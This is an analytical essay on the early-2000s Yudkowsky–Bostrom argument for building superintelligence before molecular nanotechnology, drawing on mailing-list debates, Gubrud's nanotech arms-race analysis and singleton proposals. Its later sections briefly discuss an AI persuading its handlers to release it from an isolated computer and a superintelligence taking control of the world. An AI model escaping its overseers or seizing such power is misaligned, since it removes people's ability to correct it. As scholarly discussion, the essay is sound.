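# Whether superintelligence should be developed before molecular nanotechnology

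## The argument and the people who made it

Around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom argued that humanity would be safer if it built superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology. Both technologies were hypothetical. Superintelligence meant a mind far more capable than any human's, and molecular nanotechnology meant machinery that could build large objects atom by atom. Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought either technology could end human life. But they argued that a superintelligence with good goals might protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from a superintelligence.

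### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public in his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He observed that all existing manufacturing, from chipping flint to making silicon chips, moves atoms in huge numbers at once, and he proposed handling them individually. He cited living cells as evidence that this could work. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is already a programmable machine of molecular size, because it joins small molecules in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler expected engineers to begin with machines made of protein, use those to build tougher machines out of ceramic, metal or diamond, and continue improving from there.

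The end point of that development is the assembler, a machine that bonds atoms into almost any stable pattern, a few at a time, under programmed control. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a general assembler as a machine that can build a structure to atomic precision from a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and a supply of energy.

An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler, so a population of them could grow by copying itself. Assemblers could also build nanocomputers. Drexler estimated that a purely mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage would fit into a box the size of a bacterium. He expected electronic ones to run thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of times faster than the microcomputers of the 1980s. People feared nanotechnology in its own right because assemblers could copy themselves, and the cheap computing power tied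 it to artificial intelligence. Drexler thought these developments would come within ten to fifty years, and forty years later nobody has built an assembler.

Two terms for the danger recur in the literature. "Grey goo" is an accident in which self-copying machines escape and consume the biosphere. "Nanowar", Yudkowsky's word, is a war fought with nanotechnological weapons.

### Superintelligence, Friendly AI and existential risk

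In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most capable humans at nearly everything, from scientific discovery to practical wisdom and dealing with other people. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect and nobody can hold a conversation with it. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would run on a single computer, a network or something biological.

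He also expected a superintelligence to quickly develop every technology that people could then foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. So "superintelligence first" was a plan for a superintelligence to have nanotechnology before any government or terrorist group did.

Yudkowsky proposed creating such a mind by building a seed AI. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) describes a seed AI as one that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself. It uses the intelligence it gains to redesign itself again, until it has passed human ability. The "Singularity" of the title is the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and a "Singularitarian" is someone who deliberately works to bring it about for humanity's benefit.

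A mind of this kind might not care about people. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial intellect could have any goal, and gave the example of one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into factories for them. A Friendly AI, in the vocabulary of the time, is a superintelligence whose goals are good for humanity; most researchers would now call it aligned. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly, because an agent that wants X will not willingly become one that wants Y, since that would make X less likely to happen. The same reasoning applies to the paperclip maker, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the goal that the designers choose at the start.

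Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In his view, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not qualify, because humanity as a whole could recover. He did count it as an existential disaster if civilisation survived but never got past its present technology, because it would have lost most of its potential. He therefore could not treat building neither technology as the safe default, and instead compared the two orders of development with each other.

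### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Much of the early argument took place by email. The Extropians list belonged to what Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, called "a group of transhuman technology advocates", people who hoped technology would take humans beyond their biological limits. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) collects posts from two weeks in September of that year, when members debated the writer Vernor Vinge's idea of the Singularity and whether humans could understand their successors.

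Late in 1998 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, told the list that he wanted AI quickly "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." The line survives in a reply by Billy Brown, who disagreed for two reasons. Brown thought grey goo implausible, since even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle and progress would come in small steps, with no group far ahead of the rest. He also did not want any single being to hold unlimited power, whereas Yudkowsky had written that he would trust an AI over any human. Brown preferred a large community of near-equals who could restrain one another.

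Brown's objections had no visible effect on the plan. In January 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Major Technologies* that humanity's main hope of survival lay in "a quick kill via AI", meaning an AI project that succeeded before anyone had nanotechnology to misuse. By March he put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 30%. A subscriber who signed as den Otter (1999) quoted that estimate but argued instead for building a spacecraft to escape the danger.

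Yudkowsky was not yet demanding much of the AI. In the same March message, reproduced in the satirical forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he told readers that the odds were the reason "I'm not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept". According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he came to realise between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The case for hurrying therefore predates his mature worry about the AI's goals, which is a reason to examine the word "friendly" closely wherever it appears in later versions of the argument.

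On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians. The longest section in its table of contents, by file size, was "If nanotech comes first". The SL4 list opened on 6 February for discussion of superintelligent AI, transhumanism and existential risk. Its name is short for "shock level 4", a level on a scale that Yudkowsky devised. He explained that October that the scale measures which future technologies a person can accept calmly. Galactic exploration is at level 2. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* describes level 4 as concerning the implications of superhuman intelligence.

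In April the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) brought the worry to general readers with an essay in *Wired* magazine on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He wrote that he had long considered sentient robots science fiction, until a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil persuaded him that they might be near.

The most direct exchange on the order of the two technologies took place in a thread on the Extropians list in July 2000. Dan Fabulich argued in *No nanotech before AI* that nobody had to worry about nanotechnology arriving first, because designing anything useful with it would require AI: "you have to use AI to cross the finish line." Yudkowsky replied the next day by considering what would happen if nanotechnology did arrive first. He named two key questions, military destabilisation and the effect of nanocomputers on AI. He also expected nanotechnology to enter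 the economy gradually, with materials that at first cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram. This was a much calmer view than the one in his 1999 messages.

Two weeks later, on 27 July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines gives its official purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long work on how to do this. The organisation still exists and has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute since 2013.

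Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument into academic journals. He presented an early version of *Existential Risks* in April 2001 in Palo Alto, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Yudkowsky was also a Senior Associate there. People who feared nanotechnology and people who wanted it often attended the same meetings. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, whether nanotechnology or AI would come first had been a topic at the institute's meetings since its first conference.

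Most of the surviving record of the dispute over which technology should come first is from the Extropians list, not SL4. This is partly because Yudkowsky had been making his case for more than a year when SL4 opened. The question was still unsettled on the Extropians list in June 2002, when Hal Finney asked whether AI would come first or whether people would "have to deal with nanotech before AI". Finney noted that, as far as he knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan for getting to AI within a few years.

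### The argument in four premises

Bostrom states the argument most compactly in the closing paragraph of the 2003 paper. He assumes that superintelligence, if it is feasible, will probably be built sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that gamble at some point. He argues that if superintelligence comes first, it could reduce or eliminate the danger that people will use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive its risks and then face those of superintelligence as well.

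Written out with the help of his 2002 paper, the argument has four premises:

1. **Nanotechnology is very dangerous in a world without superintelligence.** In 2002 Bostrom put its deliberate misuse at the top of a rough ranking of sudden ways for humanity to go extinct, three places above a badly programmed superintelligence.
2. **A superintelligence would protect humanity from that danger.** This can only be true of a friendly one. It must also be strong enough: Yudkowsky described the goal as a transhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe".
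3. **Nanotechnology would not make superintelligence any safer.** Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload human minds, that is, to copy them from brains into computers, and some people might prefer to reach superintelligence that way.
4. **People can influence which technology comes first.** Bostrom doubted that bans could hold for ever, but he thought that people could change the speed of different technologies and perhaps their sequence, a policy he named differential technological development.

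From these it follows that people should try to get superintelligence before nanotechnology.

Bostrom's 2003 paragraph does not state the third premise, that the gamble on superintelligence is about equally bad whether or not nanotechnology comes first. He counts gambles, and the count settles the question only if this premise holds. If a civilisation that had lived through the arrival of nanotechnology were much better at building AI safely, two smaller gambles might be preferable to one large one. The gamble on superintelligence could also be worse after nanotechnology. Eugene Leitl (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought that near-optimal nanocomputers would be very easy to build and that one could breed a superhuman AI on them from scratch. If so, nanotechnology would let people create such an AI with no idea how to make it friendly, and Bostrom's conclusion would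 be stronger than his count of gambles suggests.

Fabulich's objection concerns the fourth premise. If nanotechnology cannot progress without AI, there is nothing for anyone to do, even if the first three premises are all true.

### "First" and "soon"

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, and his last sentence adds that the way to minimise the overall risk seems to be "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible". This further conclusion does not follow from the four premises. One can get superintelligence first by slowing nanotechnology without changing the pace of AI. And if assemblers are a century away, an AI project could take eighty years and still finish first.

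To conclude that superintelligence should come soon, and not just before nanotechnology, one has to add that waiting does harm and that hurrying will not make the AI worse. Bostrom thought superintelligence might remove many existential risks besides nanotechnology and could end disease, poverty and ageing. If so, delay does harm even if nobody ever builds an assembler. On the danger of hurrying, he offered only the phrase "with great care". Care takes time, and he did not say how much care he would give up to finish a year earlier.

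In 2000, Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology was close, so for him, saying that superintelligence should come first was practically the same as saying that it should be rushed. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote in *The Plan to Singularity*, and he set 2010 as the target, with 2005 preferable. A reader who expects molecular assemblers to arrive late, or never, can agree that superintelligence should come first without seeing that as a reason to rush.

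## Why nanotechnology without superintelligence was expected to be fatal

Bostrom's argument requires only that nanotechnology be very dangerous. Yudkowsky held the stronger view that people who developed it without a superintelligence to protect them would sooner or later destroy themselves with it. His reasons changed during 1999, and the later ones are better.

### From grey goo to nanowar

In January of that year, Yudkowsky expected researchers at the Foresight Institute, or at Zyvex, a company trying to build an assembler, to publish their results naively, after which somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo. He listed goo and a nuclear war that the threat of nanotechnology might set off as the most probable ways for nanotechnology to kill everyone. When Billy Brown replied that the Foresight people had thought hard about preventing goo, Yudkowsky conceded that they might be able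 to stop malfunctioning assemblers, but wrote that "military red goo will win every single time". Red goo meant self-copying machines built as weapons.

By the summer, Yudkowsky was no longer worried about an accident with goo. He told den Otter, the list member who wanted to escape into space, that he was worried about "deliberately developed weapons" (*Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky, 1999). In November another member asked whether he still thought nanotechnology would get away from us. Yudkowsky said no, because any half-sane designer could build systems that were not vulnerable to that problem. He was worried about a war fought with nanotechnology. He had been reading about the two world wars and had come to believe that countries fighting a real war use every weapon they have.

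This was mainly a change of emphasis, since Yudkowsky was already describing a city under siege by "black goo" in a 1997 thread, with fast, precise machines at the front and a sea of biological ones behind them carrying nuclear weapons. But the change made the argument much stronger, because engineers can guard against accidents. Bostrom writes that they could avoid self-replication, keep replicators in sealed environments, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. These precautions don't help against someone who wants the replicators to spread. Bostrom adds that war can also cause accidents, since an army that keeps dangerous machines on hair-trigger alert may release them by mistake.

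### The schedule

Den Otter had argued that if nanotechnology was as powerful as Yudkowsky said, spaceflight and uploading would follow it quickly. Yudkowsky answered with a list of dates, counted from the first working assembler:

| Time after the first assembler | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military goo |
| 6 months | Spaceship technology |
| 1 year | Active shields against grey goo |
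| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| Never | Shields against military goo |

An active shield is a defensive system of nanomachines that would find and destroy hostile replicators across the whole planet, like an immune system. Yudkowsky gave no calculations for any of these dates, and probably no one could have made them in 1999, but the order in which the technologies arrive matters more than the dates.

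If shields came before weapons, nanotechnology would pose little threat of this kind, and no superintelligence would be needed to guard against it. If shields came nine months after weapons, humanity would have to rely on luck and restraint until then, which governments might manage. If shields never came, restraint would have to last forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nanowar is 2% a year. The risk is then about 1.5% over nine months and about 87% over a century. So the claim that nanotechnology is fatal, rather than just risky, depends almost entirely on the last case in the table, in which shields never come. In March 2000, Yudkowsky wished another member luck in preventing a full-scale nanowar but called the task hopeless in the long run. Yudkowsky (2000) asked at most for the war to be held off for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers.

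The schedule also counted against den Otter's plan to leave Earth. It put spaceships three months after the weapons, and a colony twenty-one months after them. Yudkowsky expected the US government to confiscate the technology from whichever company developed it. The government would then conquer the world, keep the technology secret, or fail to keep it secret and provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He thought this would end in either a dictatorship or a nanowar, and he did not see how anyone would get to build lunar colonies.

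### Whether people could build a shield

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for saying "never" across several messages. In a January 1999 exchange, he granted that the side controlling the most mass should normally win, but thought the attacker's other advantages outweighed this. In his view, an attacker can hide anywhere in the solar system, strike by surprise, and win by controlling a large mass only briefly, while a defender has to keep a fragile population alive.

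Brown did not think this settled anything. He argued that if both sides have the same technology, it is not obvious which has the advantage. Nobody can hide an economy, he pointed out, because manufacturing on that scale gives off waste heat that sensors could detect from very far away. People could live deep underground, and by the time anyone was using moons as projectiles, most people would no longer have fragile bodies. But Brown left terrorism out of account, and he admitted that a determined attacker would eventually land a large nuclear weapon on a planet, however good its missile defences, which is a big concession when the population lives on the surface.

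A shield would also have to survive ordinary weapons. In a 1998 exchange with Wei Dai, Anders Sandberg remarked that nanodefences work against nanoweapons but are no use against large weapons. Yudkowsky similarly argued that military nanomachines could simply use nuclear weapons against an active shield, and speculated that they might build fusion weapons without having to carry much uranium. Nanotechnology works at the level of chemistry and cannot change how atomic nuclei behave, so Brown ruled out a one-milligram nuclear bomb, though a one-kilogram one would not have surprised him. A shield might therefore have to face many small nuclear bombs, but not microscopic ones.

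The case for human-built shields is stronger against early, crude weapons. Bostrom had observed on the list that a replicator can copy itself without an optimal design. Forste (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, replied that a poorly designed replicator should be very easy to counter. That is a fair objection to military goo at three months, although the defenders' machines would be just as new.

Ray Kurzweil later argued for having a shield in place before an attack. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (Kurzweil, 2006) describes an attack in two phases. Replicators first spread through the world's living matter over several weeks, using about one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, which makes them very hard to notice. Then they all multiply where they are. They need fifty doublings to consume the rest, which Kurzweil estimated would take about ninety minutes. Even at a much slower fifteen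 minutes per doubling, this would take only twelve and a half hours. Nobody could design and deploy a defence in that time, so the shield would have to be in place everywhere before anyone had used such a weapon.

An attacker needs only one working replicator, while a shield has to stop every simple replicator that anyone might release. This is a good reason to expect a shield to come late, but a much weaker reason to expect no shield at all. Yudkowsky was not consistent on the second point. In November 1999 he repeated that attack was already easier than defence and that nanotechnology would make this worse, but allowed that defence might be easier under the ultimate laws of physics. Bostrom is more careful. He says that a destructive nanobot seems "considerably easier to develop" than an effective defence and that there will therefore probably be a period of vulnerability, which implies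 that the vulnerability would be temporary.

### Gubrud's arms race

People have no reliable shield against nuclear missiles either, but they have lived with them for decades because each side fears retaliation. Yudkowsky thought deterrence would not work for nanotechnology. In January 1999 he gave four reasons: nanotechnology is far more destructive than nuclear weapons, a country can develop it with less visible preparation, it is better suited to a first strike, and there is more to gain from using it. He cited *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a Foresight conference paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen.

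Gubrud borrows two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a significant advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain one by moving first. He argues that self-replicating factories worsen both kinds of instability.

In a nanotechnology arms race, a small head start could become a large advantage because assemblers copy themselves. Gubrud supposes that they might do so in as little as fifteen minutes, though early ones would probably be slower. If two rivals double their machines at the same rate but one starts a generation late, it has half as many as the other for as long as both keep doubling. At fifteen minutes per generation, a delay of one hour leaves it outnumbered sixteen to one. Gubrud thinks that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough to guarantee the success of a surprise attack. Growth slows only when both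 sides begin to run out of matter and energy, perhaps within hours, and the late starter can then catch up. The leader therefore has a strong incentive to attack before it loses its advantage.

The crisis is most unstable where no border separates the two forces, as in the oceans and in orbit. At present a missile submarine helps to keep the peace because an enemy cannot find it, but Gubrud argues that nothing that large can hide once tiny sensors fill the sea. The rival fleets would consist of huge numbers of small, intermingled machines, and the more machines there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could destroy much of the other fleet before an order to fire back arrived.

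This argument is serious, and it does not assume that anyone is mad or wicked, but it supports Yudkowsky less than he suggested. Gubrud gives little weight to self-replicating plagues. He says that a germ made to kill people with certain DNA would be dangerous to its makers, probably easy to defend against, and useless against an enemy that fights with machines. He also expects nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined, because a country that fell behind could build more warheads, and radiation might be especially damaging to nanomachines. He does think that nanotechnology would eventually undermine deterrence, through deep shelters, mass-produced interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs that could disable an arsenal in advance. Even the shelters would be destabilising, since a rival would see them as preparation for an attack. So would any active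 shield that one country built for itself.

Gubrud also says that advanced AI would cause much the same instability even without assemblers, because it would let a country automate its arms factories and armies. He thinks the worst case may be nanotechnology arriving together with AI, or after people have worked out how to build advanced AI. If assemblers come early, he writes, the world may have a better chance to get used to them. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's conclusion. Gubrud was thinking of AI systems that work for rival governments, so the two views can be reconciled only if the AI is a friendly superintelligence that takes charge of the situation.

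Gubrud's prediction also depends on what those governments do. He wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, agreements that let countries inspect one another for signs of a build-up, and ultimately an international security system that would be "in effect a single global regime". He thought inspection was feasible because the most threatening part of a nanotechnological build-up is its sheer mass. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, likewise proposed an Inner Space Treaty and wanted arms-control bodies to start on the problem early. Yudkowsky cited Gubrud on the destabilising factors but left out his proposed remedy.

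### Bradbury's reply

Robert Bradbury, another member of the Extropians list, thought that Yudkowsky underrated both countermeasures and deterrence. In July 2000 Yudkowsky had argued that merely being able to manufacture diamond automatically would give a country superior fighter jets, and that mass-produced nuclear weapons would follow soon after. Bradbury answered that diamond surface-to-air missiles would stop diamond jets. He said Yudkowsky's point would matter only if a hostile country could get from the first assembler to finished weapons much faster than the United States could develop a response, and he put other countries two to ten years behind. A country making nuclear weapons would still need uranium or plutonium, and he doubted that it could hide this from inspectors and satellites. He also doubted that it would use the weapons if it built them, because the development of biological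 weapons had not led anyone to use nuclear ones, and he saw no reason why nanoweapons should be different.

Bradbury's reply seems right for fighter jets, because a defence that shoots down most of them is good enough. It is less convincing for weapons when even one is too many, and his missiles have no obvious counterpart against a replicator that is already in the soil. The American lead he describes is also less reassuring than it sounds, because by Gubrud's calculation two years is long enough to disarm everyone else, which would give the countries that were behind good reason to panic.

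The historical record gives Bradbury some support on deterrence. Yudkowsky maintained in August 1999 that people always use technologies with military potential, and the decades since 1945 without a nuclear war count against that rule. But they are not very strong evidence that deterrence is safe. Gubrud thinks a few accidents or bad decisions would have led to nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, thirteen years after the first Soviet bomb.

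Bradbury also doubted that anyone would have a motive to start a nanowar, asking in March 2000 how anybody "in their right mind" could do so when losing would be so terrible and nanotechnology would remove the old reasons for fighting. If China wanted Taiwan, the Taiwanese could build themselves another island and move. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, assumes the same abundance but reaches the opposite conclusion, because countries that can make everything at home no longer need to trade and so have less reason to stay on good terms. Neither side has much evidence, because no country has ever been self-sufficient in that way.

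Much of this disagreement is about how fast nanotechnology would take off. In January 1999, Brown thought that if engineers learned to automate design before the first assembler existed, the leading country would be a few weeks ahead, hesitate, and end up in a short arms race and a war. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, Brown expected governments to have time to adjust and a good chance of avoiding war. Yudkowsky took the opposite view, writing in September 1999 that he feared nanotechnology more the slower it progressed, because only a fast developer could stop everyone else from getting it. By that reasoning, the gradual arrival he forecast in July 2000, which Bradbury found reassuring, was the more dangerous kind.

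### Bostrom's scenario and pre-emptive force

Bostrom accepted Gubrud's arms race as one danger. But deterrence works on people who have something to lose, and the scenario he worked out in most detail is about people whom nobody can deter.

In one scenario, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler. It is already clear that dangerous replicators will be much easier to make than a reliable immune system against them, and somebody may have put replicator designs on the internet. Most of the research that led to the assembler is public, so other laboratories will soon have their own. Bostrom thinks one can then confidently predict that the technology will reach rogue states, hate groups and eventually "lone psychopaths", and that one of them will release a replicator and destroy the biosphere.

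Bostrom's remedy, which does not involve a superintelligence, is for governments to stop assemblers from spreading until they have deployed reliable countermeasures. They would not need to ban assemblers, but they would have to limit their use temporarily and monitor compliance thoroughly. A coalition would first press unwilling countries to join. If persuasion failed, it would threaten force and, as a last resort, use it, even against a country that had attacked nobody. Bostrom justifies this by arguing that unregulated development is worse than firing nuclear missiles in random directions. He wants the intervention to be no larger than necessary, and suggests that it might be right to compensate the country's people afterwards.

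Den Otter told Yudkowsky that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was a great idea and probably the reason everyone was still alive. In his September 1999 reply, Yudkowsky agreed that the spread of dangerous technology should be stopped, and said that if Zyvex got nanotechnology, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" to keep anyone else from having it. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

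Bostrom's own description of the problem suggests that a ban on assemblers would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large, conspicuous plants, which inspectors can watch for. Assemblers need neither, and Bostrom says that even one breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could be terminal. The inspections Gubrud had in mind would not help much, since they are designed to find huge masses of weapons and a terrorist needs only one small replicator. A ban could work for a few years while very few laboratories were able to build an assembler, but whether that would be long enough depends on how long the shield takes to develop. A coalition strong enough to police every laboratory on Earth also might not give up that power, and Bostrom counts a permanent repressive world government as an existential disaster.

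### How fatal

A nanowar could be the worst event in history and still leave survivors. In Brown's own bad scenario, some soldiers and leaders on the winning side survive with the tools to rebuild civilisation. Bradbury thought in July 1999 that nobody could eliminate a civilisation that was close to nanotechnology and had even a minimal defence. Even Yudkowsky hoped that a few people might escape and finish building a seed AI "in sealed globes orbiting the ashes of Earth". By Bostrom's definition, a war from which humanity recovers is not an existential disaster, however many people it kills. The armies in Gubrud's argument are trying to defeat each other, not to kill everyone, so his argument supports a risk of enormous wars more strongly than a risk of extinction. The danger of extinction comes mostly from replicators that somebody releases to destroy the biosphere. The evidence about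 these is the thinnest, since nobody has built one or tried to stop one.

The premise Bostrom needs still seems to hold. If general assemblers became cheap and common before anyone had a shield, the risk would be substantial, and neither deterrence nor inspection would remove all of it. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster is not justified, because it requires a shield to be impossible and he gave reasons only for thinking it would be difficult. Nobody has worked out where the risk lies between substantial and nearly certain. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for nanotechnology and offered his ranking of the dangers only as a basis for discussion.

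## How a superintelligence was supposed to protect against nanotechnology

Bostrom's second premise is that a friendly superintelligence would protect people from nanotechnological weapons. He said little about how. His 2002 paper gives the question two sentences, one about policy advice and one about faster research. An appendix mentions a friendly superintelligence as one of the agencies that might end up in charge of the world. Being in charge of the world would take a great deal of power, which giving advice does not require, and the two roles deal with different parts of the danger.

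### Policy advice

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be better than any human at predicting the results of policies. It could also estimate what people would conclude if they knew more and had thought about a question for a very long time. A government worried about assemblers might ask it which inspections would work, or how to word a treaty that every rival would sign. The AI would need excellent judgement about people and institutions, but no authority, because humans would still make the decisions.

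However, governments often don't follow the good advice they already have. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway. In 1997, Gubrud described how a nanotechnological arms race would start and which agreements might prevent it. Bostrom adds that hard bargaining could make it impossible to buy off every irresponsible country, even if all of them would be better off under a treaty.

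Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, suggest that a superintelligence could find deals that benefit everyone, and that countries would want it as a negotiator. This would help prevent the kind of war Gubrud feared, between governments frightened of each other, but not an attack by Bostrom's lone psychopath, who doesn't want a deal.

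Advice from an AI only slightly better than human experts is still useful. Rival AIs are more of a problem, because if each government has its own adviser, some governments will ask how to win the arms race rather than end it. By Gubrud's reasoning, the correct answer to that question may be to strike first.

A superintelligence meant only to advise might not stay in that role. Bostrom thought that even if it ran on an isolated computer and could communicate only through text, it might persuade its handlers to release it. An AI that persuasive could probably also talk governments into a treaty, but the governments would then arguably no longer be making the decisions.

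### Faster research on defences

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence would shorten the period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and the deployment of adequate defences, because it would make progress in nanotechnology much faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it could matter to shorten the gap between the arrival of dangerous replicators and the completion of a shield. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 4% in each year of the gap. The chance of getting through *t* years safely is then 0.96 to the power *t*, so the total risk over a five-year gap is about 18%. If a superintelligence cuts the gap to six months, the risk falls to about 2%. Nobody has a real estimate of either the gap or the yearly risk.

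The calculation assumes that the superintelligence speeds up only the development of the shield. But an AI that can design defensive nanomachines can design weapons too, and faster progress would put assemblers into more hands sooner. If the dangerous developments also happen ten times as fast, each year carries ten times the risk, and shortening the gap makes no difference to the total.

| What happens ten times as fast | Length of the gap | Risk over the whole gap |
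|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 years | 18% |
| The shield | 6 months | 2% |
| The shield and half of the danger | 6 months | 11% |
| The shield and all of the danger | 6 months | 18% |

The real effect would probably be between 2% and 18%. Faster engineering would probably make assemblers spread and weapons improve sooner, but it would not make a border dispute reach a crisis, or a cult decide to kill everyone, ten times sooner.

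In the same section of his 2002 paper, Bostrom says that developments which advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so increase their lead over potential enemies. By this rule, faster progress does not protect anyone by itself. The superintelligence would have to work mainly on defence, and someone would have to keep its weapon designs away from people who would use them. Secrecy would be needed early, because Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly. Building superintelligence first would therefore make nanotechnology arrive sooner, and if the technology leaked, the dangerous period would also start sooner.

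An AI that is only partly superhuman could make matters worse. If replicators are easier to develop than defences, as Bostrom thought, an AI that gradually gets better at engineering will be able to design replicators before it can design defences against them. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, in which case this stage would be over before many people could exploit it. If the step takes twenty years, and several governments and companies own such systems, AI itself will have started the vulnerable period, which may then last a long time. Bostrom's argument for faster research is therefore much stronger if AI improves suddenly.

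Ray Kurzweil, whose essay on nanotechnology's dangers called for a shield before any attack, also expected AI to help provide one. In a July 2005 lecture (printed as Kurzweil 2006), he described biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI as successive challenges, each supplying the defence against the one before. His general rule was that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge." He thought nanobots could protect people from rogue viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from rogue nanobots.

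That is a reasonable rule for designing a shield, but intelligence doesn't guarantee that the shield will be ready in time. A replicator doesn't need to be intelligent, and even a brilliant defence would be useless against the ninety-minute attack Kurzweil described if it arrived the next day.

Kurzweil also noticed that deploying a self-replicating immune system would be hard to tell apart from an attack, because it would have to spread quietly through the whole biosphere, as the attack he imagined does at first. "But how can you tell?" he asked, and left the question open. A superintelligence might design a shield in an afternoon, but putting that research to use would require either enough trust to get every country's permission or enough power to release the shield without it.

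Kurzweil named nanotechnology as the next major challenge and put human-level AI after it; he was not arguing that AI should come first. He also admitted that his series of defences ends with AI, since nothing would protect people from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. His only recommendation against that threat was that society build its best values into the technology, and he conceded that this was not foolproof.

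### A singleton

If Yudkowsky was right that no shield can ever stop military goo, faster research will not end the danger. Somebody has to stop anyone, anywhere, from ever building the weapons, and a singleton could do this. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". It must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

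A friendly superintelligence could be a singleton if nobody else was strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else could also be one. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. This matters here because Yudkowsky had imagined attackers hiding anywhere in the solar system.

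Bostrom lists dangerous arms races among the problems that a singleton would solve, citing Gubrud on nanotechnology. A singleton has no equal to fear, and it can stop the countries beneath it from arming. To stop them, a superintelligence would have to find every hidden assembler laboratory before anyone released a replicator, and overcome any army that resisted. Bostrom thought it might manage both, because he expected it to develop weapons "probably capable of safely disarming a nuclear power" and thought it quite possible that no one could rival it. A superintelligence could plausibly eliminate the risk from nanotechnology, rather than just reduce it, only with this kind of power.

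A ruling superintelligence need not interfere much in daily life. Bostrom imagines one that people hardly notice, which enforces a few background conditions such as security and lets many different independent groups pursue their own goals. But it must be able to overrule every state to guarantee that none ever builds nanotechnological weapons, so people would have to rely on it to leave them alone in everything else.

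When one country is badly run today, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may emigrate, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. None of this could happen if a singleton ran the whole world badly, and Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control could last forever. In 2002 he also warned that a small group might control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. The world might then reflect only that group's peculiar values, which he would consider an existential disaster for some sets of values. A superintelligence could therefore remove the risk from nanotechnology completely and still ruin the future, even if its programmers made no technical mistake.

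Creating a singleton is also dangerous. Bostrom grants that doing so by force is risky when other countries have significant power. Turchin and colleagues object that a plan to take over the world with the first advanced AI gives people a motive to militarise AI. A country that learns a rival's AI is about to disarm it has the same reason to strike first as a country losing Gubrud's arms race.

If several AIs are similarly strong, none is a singleton, although they might agree to act as one. Turchin and colleagues consider a network of AIs that keep one another in balance and jointly stop any rogue AI from taking over. Such a network might also police nanotechnology if nearly all its members aimed to stop nanotechnological weapons. It would fail if one of the AIs served a government secretly building them.

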